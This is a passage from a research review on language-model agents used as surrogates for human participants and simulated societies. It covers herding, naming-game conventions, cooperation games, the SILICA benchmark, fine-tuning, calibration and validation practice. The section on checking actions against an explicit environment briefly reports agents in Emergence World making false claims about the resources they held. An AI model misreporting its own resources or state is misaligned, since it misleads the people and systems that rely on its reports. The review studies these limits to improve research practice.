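When a surrogate fails to predict an individual, missing information about the person is a better explanation than missing grounding. Interviews helped Park's agents predict survey answers, even though they gave the model no body, but did not help them predict choices in games played for real money. Models may lack something that real stakes provide, or an interview about someone's life may reveal little about how they divide money with strangers. Giving the agents each participant's choices from earlier games would help separate these explanations. If predictions improved greatly, the agents had mainly lacked information.

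This explanation does not work for the word experiments, because they compare models with the average person. A prompt about what people in general associate with "justice" does not need to include a biography.

Memorisation explains suspicious successes better than it explains failures. The human word ratings were public, so some models may have read them during training, which may partly explain why larger models rated words better. But the results of the German listing experiment were also public, and larger models did no better on that task. If memorisation explains the better ratings, it is unclear why it did not also improve the lists.

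### Predictions without a body

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the published version of the work by Hewitt and colleagues, includes many survey experiments that appeared only after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their results. GPT-4 predicted which treatments would have larger effects on a representative sample of Americans. A comment published by QUT, an Australian university, objects that simulated respondents lack lived experience and local knowledge, but GPT-4 made these predictions without either.

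However, a survey experiment is an easy case for a system trained on text. Participants typically read something on a screen and choose an answer, so their bodies have little effect on the result. Success on such a task is weak evidence that a model could predict what people eat when they are hungry or how nurses behave at the end of a night shift.

Forecasts of world events are a broader test. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares professional forecasters with AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 set by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

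The AI systems nearly closed the gap in about a year without acquiring a body or a personal stake, which is strong evidence against the claim that a system needs either one to make good predictions about the world. Human forecasters also predict events far from their own lives. For example, a professional can estimate the chance of a dock strike in another country without having worked on a dock.

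But a system can forecast without simulating anyone. It can estimate the chance of a strike from how often earlier negotiations failed, without representing what any docker wants or fears. It might forecast the strike correctly and still write an unconvincing interview with one of the strikers, or fail to predict which of two dockers would cross the picket line. Forecasting questions also tend to concern group outcomes, where individual differences can partly cancel out.

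The measured limits are therefore narrower than the usual argument about models' lack of bodies suggests. Models mention feelings too rarely when they write freely about abstract concepts, and their ratings of how words relate to movement remain less humanlike than their ratings of how words relate to the senses. Hunger, fatigue, real losses or a shared past could plausibly make simulated people behave more realistically, but this claim rests mainly on argument. Testing it requires measuring what people do in those conditions, which further comparisons of word ratings don't do.

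## How individual faults affect simulated groups

In most of the experiments so far, one agent answered questions or dealt with a single partner. In a simulated town or market, agents read each other's output, so a fault in one agent can change the behaviour of many. The language model's limitations can therefore affect the whole simulated society as well as each agent, and the society may look plausible without being a valid model of a real one. Taillandier and colleagues call this problem the micro-to-macro validity gap.

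Tests of single agents cannot show how much their faults will affect a simulated group, because interaction can reduce or amplify those effects. Agents' errors may cancel out or grow, or all the agents may drift towards whatever the underlying model tends to produce.

### Errors that cancel, grow or converge

Individual errors largely cancel when they are independent and the agents average their opinions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses the DeGroot model of opinion change as a reference for simulations. In this model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with the average of its neighbours' opinions. Suppose 100 agents should hold an opinion of 50 on a 100-point scale, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If every agent averages all 100 opinions, the group settles on the mean, which is typically only 1 point off. But if the model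 also makes every agent's opinion 8 points too high, the group settles near 58, and adding more agents does not reduce that shared error.

Errors can grow when agents see and follow one another's choices. In Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. In markets that displayed earlier downloads, songs with an early lead attracted more downloads, and different songs succeeded in different markets. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some conditions, it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

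When agents chose independently, two random groups of 720 agents recommended the songs in almost identical proportions, so the randomness of individual choices cancelled out. When agents could see recommendation counts, eight groups with the same model and songs diverged. In all 13 models, when the songs were sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later share better than its appeal to independent agents did.

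People showed the same pattern with sorted songs. When the songs were in random order, groups of agents diverged more than human groups did, whichever model the agents used. With sorted songs, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people, while the eight models without reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's participants could listen to the songs, while the agents only read lyrics.

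Agents can also converge on an outcome that their model is biased towards. The clearest evidence comes from the naming game, in which a program repeatedly pairs agents at random. Each agent picks a name from a list, and both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Agents chose from ten letters of the alphabet and saw only their own last five interactions. Each group came to agree on a single letter, but some letters won more often than others, even with Claude and Llama 2, which had no detectable preference on their first choice.

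The preference came from how agents reacted to their history. In one test with only the letters M and Q, an agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, next chose M with a probability of 0.85. An agent that had tried Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q with a probability of only 0.45. Over many interactions, such differences lead a group to favour one letter.

The tendency becomes stronger in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups that chose between two words, using probabilities extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the groups grew. Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement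 chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A group's preference can be the opposite of an individual's. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which includes tests on Gemma 3 27B, reports that a strong initial majority can also override a group's usual preference, but only with some models and pairs of opinions.

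Taillandier's team expects something similar in long simulations of social life, where agents with different personas may all drift towards the model's default view. This would be easy to miss because repeated runs would give similar results.

### Proposed measurements of the gap

To track whether agents are becoming too similar, Taillandier and colleagues propose a dynamic homogenisation index:

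DHI(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) / Var(X₀)

X₀ stands for the agents' starting positions on some scale, and Xₜ for their positions after t rounds of interaction. The index is 0 if the variance has not changed, 1 if all the agents hold the same position, and negative if they have moved apart. In the following invented example, five agents rate their support for a new road from 0 to 100.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance | DHI |
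|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 0 |
| Agreement in the middle | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 50 | 0.94 |
| Agreement in favour | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 80 | 50 | 0.94 |
| Polarisation | 0, 20, 50, 80, 100 | 50 | 1,360 | −0.70 |

The index has the same value for both kinds of agreement, so a researcher would also need the average to see that one group had moved 30 points. People also often grow more alike when they talk, so a value of 0.94 is a fault only if people in the same discussion would have kept more of their differences. Because the index compares agents with their own starting point, a population that was too uniform from the beginning could score 0.

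The team also proposes a test of whether interaction matters. A researcher would rerun the simulation, replacing the language model agents with simple ones that ignore each other and choose at random, with fixed probabilities that match how often the original agents made each choice. If both versions produce the same overall pattern, within a margin set in advance from the differences between repeated runs, the agents' conversations probably do not explain it.

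The test's result could depend on when the researcher measures the agents' choices. Suppose 24 agents start out evenly split between two names and end up all using one. Simple agents matched to the starting split would stay divided, so the researcher would correctly conclude that interaction produced the agreement. If the simple agents were instead matched to the final choices, they would all use one name from the beginning, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that interaction had no effect.

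Taillandier and colleagues offer the index and the test as proposals for future experiments. They have not measured either in a simulation.

### The same total from different behaviour

The most direct comparison between a simulated group and a real one uses a prisoner's dilemma played on a network. In an earlier experiment with human players, each player chose every round either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 units if both cooperated, 10 if only the player defected, and nothing otherwise. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

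In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put agents in the same positions. They labelled the choices "green" and "brown" to make models less likely to recognise the game. Nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. The researchers used Llama 4, the closest match to the human results, for the rest of the study. With this model, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people.

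Choosing the best of nine models makes some resemblance on the lattice likely. The match on the second network is better evidence, since that network wasn't used to choose the model. The researchers also ran a version of each network in which neighbours changed every round. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

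| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Varied, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Varied, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Even a perfect match between the averages would not show that the agents behave like people. A 30 per cent cooperation rate could result from 30 per cent of players always cooperating and the rest never doing so, from every player cooperating at random 30 per cent of the time, or from players cooperating only when enough of their neighbours have just done so. Adding a few dedicated cooperators to the network would change the other players' behaviour only in the third case. Specialists in simulation use the term equifinality when different processes produce the same result. In a traditional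 simulation, researchers can at least read the rules that the agents follow, but a language model's rules are implicit in its parameters.

The spread between players helps rule out some of these explanations. On the lattice, the spread was 0.069 for the agents and 0.170 for people, so the simulation had too few habitual cooperators and defectors. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that a simulation's ability to reveal new social patterns depends substantially on such differences. For example, a boycott may begin only because a few people are willing to join before anyone else does.

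On the varied network with fixed neighbours, the Llama agents' cooperation rates were spread about as widely as the humans'. Ferraz de Arruda's team still found that players who cooperated at random, all with the same probability, matched the human distribution better, at a distance of 0.074 compared with 0.091 for the Llama agents. But the team had set that probability to the human average. The Llama agents' average was 0.091 lower, which is enough to account for their whole distance.

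The agents' responses to their neighbours are stronger evidence of a different mechanism. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the relationship depended on the player's own last choice. On the lattice, the chance that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 40-point gap to about 26 points but did not correct the reversed response after defection. Anyone using these agents to test a policy that works through neighbours' example could therefore get the direction of its effect wrong.

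### Five games with human benchmarks

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) extends this kind of comparison to five games, using a test system called SILICA. The study covers 9,115 runs of twelve open-weight models: seven Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3 mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill 7B. All twelve fit on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

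The games are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, the 11-20 money request game and the naming game. For most results, Bin Tareaf fixed in advance how close to the human average counted as a match. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Behaviour | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the common pot, round 1 | 50% of tokens | 8 of 11 |
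| Contribution to the common pot, round 10 | 15% of tokens | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20 to 50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Gift to a passive partner | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |
| Group agrees on a name | Always | 10 of 12 in most runs |

In the public goods game, most models matched people in the first round, before the agents had seen one another's choices, but none did after ten rounds. As with Teo's agents, contributions mostly did not fall over the rounds as people's do. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same, and only Qwen3-32B gave less, having started at just 15 per cent. The first-round match may be weak evidence that the models behave like people, since half is an obvious amount to give. Qwen3-14B gave half in both the first round and the last. A simple program whose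 agents copy how people respond to others' contributions did better, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent.

SILICA also let agents pay to take points from other players. This kind of punishment raised contributions in a well-known human experiment, but in SILICA it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 per cent of the tokens. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Testing agents in isolation could not have revealed this group effect.

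### Rewording the rules and changing the payoffs

Agents' sensitivity to rewording can also affect whole groups. In some tests, Bin Tareaf presented the same information differently, for example by putting a persona in a table instead of a sentence. In others, he changed what the agents knew or how they worked, for example by giving them a selfish persona or asking them to reason step by step. The first kind of change had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons and the second in 56 of 111.

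Presentation alone affected results less often, but its effects could be very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 points for Llama 3.1. When the personas were put in a table, the share of Phi-3 groups that agreed on a name fell from 90 per cent to zero.

SILICA also tests for contamination from published results, by changing the payoffs so that the usual human behaviour no longer benefits the player. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as people tend to do in the ordinary game.

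The most detailed test uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wanted the most points would reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it.

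Only offers from 30 to 40 points can show whether a model is relying on memory or calculation, because both lead it to reject lower offers and accept higher ones. When the models made their own offers, seven of the nine never proposed an amount in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both versions of the game.

Only R1-Distill set its threshold where the new payoffs required. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted those of 40 or more. It was also the only model trained to reason at length, and Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning. R1-Distill is a single small model and completed only part of the programme, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

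The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, which was not far enough. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to the human one in the ordinary game, but accepting those offers now lost it 7 and 3 points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

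An average rejection rate would hide these differences. A model that refused every offer would choose correctly on six of the nine offers and lose nothing on a seventh, so it could appear to understand the new payoffs.

### The dispute over the naming game

In the naming game, a researcher can easily mistake a shared preference for a social process. Flint Ashery and colleagues presented their groups' agreement as the spontaneous emergence of a convention. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might just be reproducing training data about such games. They described the rules to 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most identified the game as a coordination game and recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would converge.

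Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models interpreted the game as having a single opponent. If agents kept to the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. They also pointed out that a few agents that always use another name can overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the models were following a fixed script.

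The reply is convincing about which name the agents settle on, because an agent could not have learned from a textbook to choose M over Q. It is less convincing about why agents try to match at all, because the prompt awarded 100 points for a match and deducted 50 for a mismatch. Their agreement may therefore show little more than an ability to follow incentives.

SILICA's version of the game at first seemed to support the sceptics. In six models, groups of 24 agents reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect it. In the five models with detailed records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. Agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten. The agents had therefore agreed before they could influence one another, although the result looked like a convention formed by the group.

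Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program recorded the first name whenever it could not read an answer. Bin Tareaf therefore repeated the game with a different random order for each agent and a random name in place of each unreadable answer. The five models now took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, and Gemma 2 took 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The agents were therefore negotiating to some extent, which the shared order had hidden.

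The agents also shared a preference for the name itself, since the five models and Gemma 2 still settled on the same name when the lists were shuffled. This preference probably made agreement easier. Every model that agreed did so faster than the simple agents of the classic naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions.

Flint Ashery's team shuffled the letters for each agent at every interaction, so the fault in SILICA's list does not undermine the original experiment. The team also left out the letter A, because agents overwhelmingly chose it when offered the whole alphabet. A later study, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), found no significant preference among the ten remaining letters in 2,000 first choices by Gemini 2.0 Flash. That result does not rule out the kind of bias that appears only once agents have a history.

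Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, suggest a stricter test of whether a group has formed a norm. Its members must be able to reward or punish one another in ways that affect their behaviour, and similar groups must be able to settle on different outcomes. The original naming game meets both conditions, but the second only weakly, because groups settle on some letters much more often than others. SILICA's shuffled groups would probably fail if they kept returning to the same name, but three runs per model are too few to be sure.

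By this standard, whether a convention counts as a norm can depend on the number of agents. In a simulation of a small village, different customs might develop in different runs, as they do in real villages, but adding more villagers could alone remove that variety.

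## Repairs to simulations and the uses the evidence supports

A researcher whose simulated society has faults like these has to repair the simulation or use it for something else. Several teams have tried repairs. Whether the repairs are worth the effort depends on how useful a working simulation would be.

### The case for simulation

Advocates value simulation mainly for studies that researchers could not otherwise run. Anthis and colleagues mention students and researchers in low-income countries, who often cannot afford to pay hundreds of participants. Simulation could also show how much a result depends on a study's design. Small choices of method can lead to opposite conclusions, so a researcher could simulate hundreds of versions of a study, then run the versions that seem to matter with human participants. In the long run, the team hopes to simulate events that no experiment could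 create, such as a change in national policy, and to check parts of the simulation in smaller human studies.

For now, they defend using simulations in pilot and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm because a later study with people can expose it. They accept that current simulations are too uniform, misrepresent some groups and agree too readily, and that simulations may also reach human-like answers in ways people would not, or fail in unfamiliar situations. They consider these problems tractable. They argue that researchers have to test how far the method will go because theory can only partly predict it.

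In tests by Hewitt's team, GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments at least as well as human forecasters did. But Anthis and colleagues point out that the team did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the results that people found hard to predict. Those results matter because a simulation adds little to science if it is right only when everyone would have guessed correctly.

### The cost of realism

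Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), argue that realistic agents can make a simulation harder to explain, even if developers fix every technical fault. Their example is a model of how new products spread, which Frank Bass published in 1969:

new buyers = (p + q × share who already own it) × share who do not

Here p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of other people. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, 1 per cent of the population buys the product in the first year. Once half the population owns it, 4.25 per cent of the whole population buys it in a year. A researcher changes q and runs the model again to find out what word of mouth contributes.

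Zeng's team imagines replacing the Bass model's formula with 100 language model agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. A step in the Bass model often stands for a year, while a conversation lasts minutes. If Novy and Stony talk once a year, one chat has to represent a year's change of mind, but simulating every chat would be expensive and produce mostly trivial text. Without instructions, the agents may talk about unrelated subjects such as the weather. If the prompt tells them to evaluate the product, the researcher has scripted the discussion, and if it tells them to buy after six advertisements, they don't need to talk. Stony must also resist a single enthusiastic story from Novy yet be able to change over decades. The researcher ends up with a sales curve and a huge amount of dialogue, but no parameter equivalent to q to adjust.

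This thought experiment identifies a difficulty but does not measure it. A researcher could estimate something like q by varying how many of an agent's neighbours own the product and recording how often the agent buys it. That would take many runs and would describe only the agents' response to their neighbours, which may differ from people's. The objection also matters much less to someone who wants a forecast and does not need an explanation.

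### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning on human data is meant to make the model itself more human. Marcel Binz and colleagues created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments. According to Anthis and colleagues, it outperforms existing cognitive models, the mathematical models psychologists write to explain behaviour. Its activations also predict people's brain activity in scans more consistently than the original Llama's do.

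*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with 19 other models on economic games, personality questionnaires and tests of knowledge. It ranked the models twice, once by how well they predicted individuals or solved problems, and once by how closely their answers matched the distribution of human answers. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Spread of answers (people = 1) | Error in the average (human standard deviations) | Rank, individual | Rank, distribution |
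|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 4 | 11 |

Centaur comes much closer to the human spread than the general-purpose models do, but it predicts individuals poorly. Given all but one of a person's answers to a personality questionnaire, it predicted the missing answer correctly 36 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 5. Llama 3.3 70B, a closely related model without the psychology training, was correct 44 per cent of the time, so the training may have made this task harder.

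Part of the trade-off comes from the scoring. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain profile answer "yes". A model that always predicts "yes" for them is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that reproduces their variety by predicting "yes" at random 60 per cent of the time is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Huang, Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 650,000 of their own examples. The models' scores improved by 46 to 63 per cent for distributions and by 4 to 12 per cent for individuals, so both kinds of score can improve together. However, the training examples came from the same sources as the test questions, and earlier fine-tuned models, including the digital twins, lost much of their advantage on new studies.

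### Guiding the model through a decision

*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) changed only the prompt. In one of its experiments, four people in turn can buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Waiting costs $1 per period, and each earlier purchase adds a period to the wait. In the first version nobody knows the product's value, while in the second each person has an even chance of knowing it, so an empty queue suggests that informed people have declined to buy. In the second version, uninformed people bought less often when the queue was empty and were less put off by long queues.

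With the original instructions, GPT-4o ignored what the queue revealed. It calculated that the product was worth $1.75 on average and bought it only when the wait was one period. The researchers then added a description of both versions of the experiment. In a further test, they also told the model to start with a belief, consider what the visible cue suggests and update the belief. The table shows how the presence of informed buyers changed purchases. A negative number in the first column means fewer purchases at an empty queue, and a positive number in the second means waiting deterred fewer buyers.

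| Who chose | Empty queue | Longer waits |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| People, two repeats of the study | −0.84, −1.09 | 0.22, 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o, experiment described | −0.77 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o, experiment described and reasoning guided | −0.42 | 1.60 |

The fourth row has no second estimate because GPT-4o never bought when the wait was longer than one period. The full prompt also reproduced the main findings of a crowdfunding experiment and a survey about grocery prices. It worked on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as well. For the grocery survey, describing the experiment was enough. Without that description, GPT-4o treated free groceries as a pricing error and declined them.

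Kong and colleagues counted a result as a success if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human result. Effect sizes matched less well. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's response to an empty queue was half the smallest human estimate, and its tolerance of longer waits was almost twice the largest.

A bigger problem is finding a source for the guidance. For a published study, a researcher can use the original authors' explanation of their result, but in a new experiment, how people reason may be what the researcher wants to discover. Kong's team suggests asking a few people to think aloud in a pilot study, then refining the prompt as results come in. Describing both versions of the experiment also reveals what the researcher is varying, and cues of this kind made gpt-oss-120B conform in Bose's version of the Asch experiment.

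### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Calibration adjusts a simulation until it agrees with data from real people. Researchers can calibrate either the simulated behaviour or the final estimate. Manning and Horton calibrated behaviour by choosing a mixture of instructions to fit students' requests in the 11-20 game. Anthis and colleagues mention analysing simulated and human data together.

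Suppose that a survey reaches 100 randomly chosen people, and that a program simulates each of them and many thousands of others from the same population. The 100 pairs of answers reveal the simulation's average error, which the researcher can subtract. With the best possible weighting of the simulated answers, the combined estimate is about as precise as a survey of

100 / (1 − r²) people

where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their surrogates. If r is 0.7, the 100 people are worth 196. If r is 0.20, the average that Peng's team found for digital twins, they are worth 104. Calibration can therefore remove the bias from a simulated average, but with current surrogates nearly all the precision still comes from the human sample.

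A correction that works for one question may also be wrong for the next, so each new question needs its own human answers. Kong and colleagues point out that these data are expensive and often unavailable for the complex decisions where simulation would be most useful. Data are also scarce for many demographic groups, and Taillandier and colleagues warn that relying on existing datasets can reinforce the gaps in them.

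### Checking actions against an explicit environment

Some designs limit what the language model decides. In Concordia, a system published in 2023, an agent proposes an action in words, and a separate component interprets the proposal, checks whether the action is possible and updates the simulated world. Hybrid agent-based models combine language models with traditional simulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to many individuals. The program keeps track of money, places and physical quantities, and the language model makes only certain judgements.

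Taillandier and colleagues describe how this could work for farmers who face water restrictions in a drought.

1. The program calculates how much water each field needs and records the farmer's debts, past harvests and legal allowance.
2. A small language model scores three things from 0 to 1: the farmer's attitude to irrigating, the influence of neighbours' behaviour, and how much control the farmer feels. The program combines them into an intention, using weights that sum to one.
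3. The program multiplies the intention by the water the field needs, reduces the result if it breaks a legal or physical limit, and subtracts the water from the river or pond.

Suppose the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The intention is then 0.68. If the field needs 100 cubic metres, the farmer tries to take 68, but a legal limit caps this at 50.

In preliminary tests in Emergence World, an environment for groups of agents, agents conversed plausibly while making false claims about the resources they had. A program that keeps its own record of each agent's resources can stop agents from acting on such claims, for example by blocking a sale of grain that an agent does not own.

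A simulated action can be physically valid even when the model of the person is wrong. The real farmer might have taken only 30 cubic metres to spare a neighbour downstream. Taking 50 is legal, the river contains enough water and its level falls by the right amount, so the program does not detect the mistake. The limit can also hide errors, because it would reduce a language model's proposal of 95 cubic metres to the same 50. The difference would appear only if the limit rose, and a government may want to use the simulation to study a change in the limit.

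Taillandier and colleagues call it "physics washing" when accurate physics gives undeserved credibility to an untested model of behaviour. For example, an evacuation simulation may reproduce every road in a city while a prompt determines when residents panic. The irrigation model itself is only a blueprint, and its conversion of intentions into litres of water is an assumption that would need checking against water meter readings.

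### Four uses and the evidence they need

Taillandier and colleagues rank the uses of simulation by how much they demand of the agents. Training games demand the least, because an exercise can work without reproducing how people behave on average. A trainee therapist could practise asking difficult questions of a simulated patient, even if the patient is unusually ill. Zeng and colleagues recommend clinical role-play and mock trials, among other uses. They are less sure about using agents to help a group of people reach a shared understanding. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they rated language model agents as strong for this purpose, but in the published version they rate them as mixed and urge caution where trust and consensus matter.

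Exploratory work uses a simulation to find ideas. A health agency could ask simulated patients to explain a dosing leaflet in their own words, and look for misreadings its staff had not expected. It could then test the leaflet on real patients to see whether they make the same mistakes. If all the simulated patients understood the leaflet, the agency would learn little, because simulations often miss unusual responses.

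To support a causal explanation, a simulation must do much more than match human averages. In the network experiment by Ferraz de Arruda's team, agents cooperated nearly as often as people but responded to their neighbours differently. For a question such as whether farmers save water because their neighbours do, Taillandier's team would allow only a hybrid model, and only if it explains the human data better than a simple rule fitted to the same data.

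Taillandier and colleagues consider the use of language model agents unsupported for precise numerical prediction, such as predicting a party's share of the vote. This is consistent with evidence that simulated survey averages are inaccurate and that simulated experiments inflate effects. A campaign with ten possible messages could still reasonably use a simulation to choose three to test on voters, but not to estimate how many votes each would win.

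### How much to claim from averages and variation

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* proposes judging a simulation by the average and the spread of its agents' behaviour. If the average matches people's but the agents vary too little, researchers can describe general patterns in the group. They should be cautious about exact proportions and should not interpret individual agents' choices. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may be unusable as evidence about people.

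The paper's example of the first case is a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did. A researcher could use GPT-4's guesses to report that people's guesses cluster at those points, but not what share of people would choose each one.

Many studies do not collect enough evidence to apply the rule. The paper reviews 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, of which 14 compared agents with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found that the agents varied too little. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of these checked both the average and the variation.

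Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, since even shuffled predictions can pass them. The rule also does not cover agents that vary too much, as GPT-3.5 did in the 11-20 game.

### Checks that a study should report

Before the health agency uses a simulation to choose between two leaflets, it should run the identical simulation several times. If one leaflet scores three percentage points higher than the other, but its own score varies by five points between runs, the simulation has not shown a difference between them.

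The agency should then reword the instructions and personas and reverse the order of the answer options. In Bin Tareaf's SILICA experiments, these changes were enough to reverse what some models did. Of the 21 studies in the review, 20 tested whether their results held up under some change of this kind, but nine of those varied only one factor. The agency should also use models from several developers and report all the results, including conflicting ones. A pattern that appears in only one model may come from that model's training.

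Comparing the simulation with a simple baseline shows whether the language model adds anything. For the leaflets, the baseline could be a formula that predicts misreadings from sentence length and the reader's education, fitted to the same human data as the simulation. Taillandier and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large an improvement would matter. If the formula's predictions are wrong by 6 percentage points on average and the simulation's by 5.8, the agency might as well use the formula.

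Finally, the agency needs human answers that it has not used to write the prompts, tune or calibrate the model, or choose between models, and that are not in the model's training data. Anthis and colleagues found only three studies that had tested simulations on new or unpublished data. They recommend publishing a simulation's predictions, along with forecasts from human experts, before collecting the human data. Researchers could then see whether the simulation correctly predicted any results that the experts got wrong.
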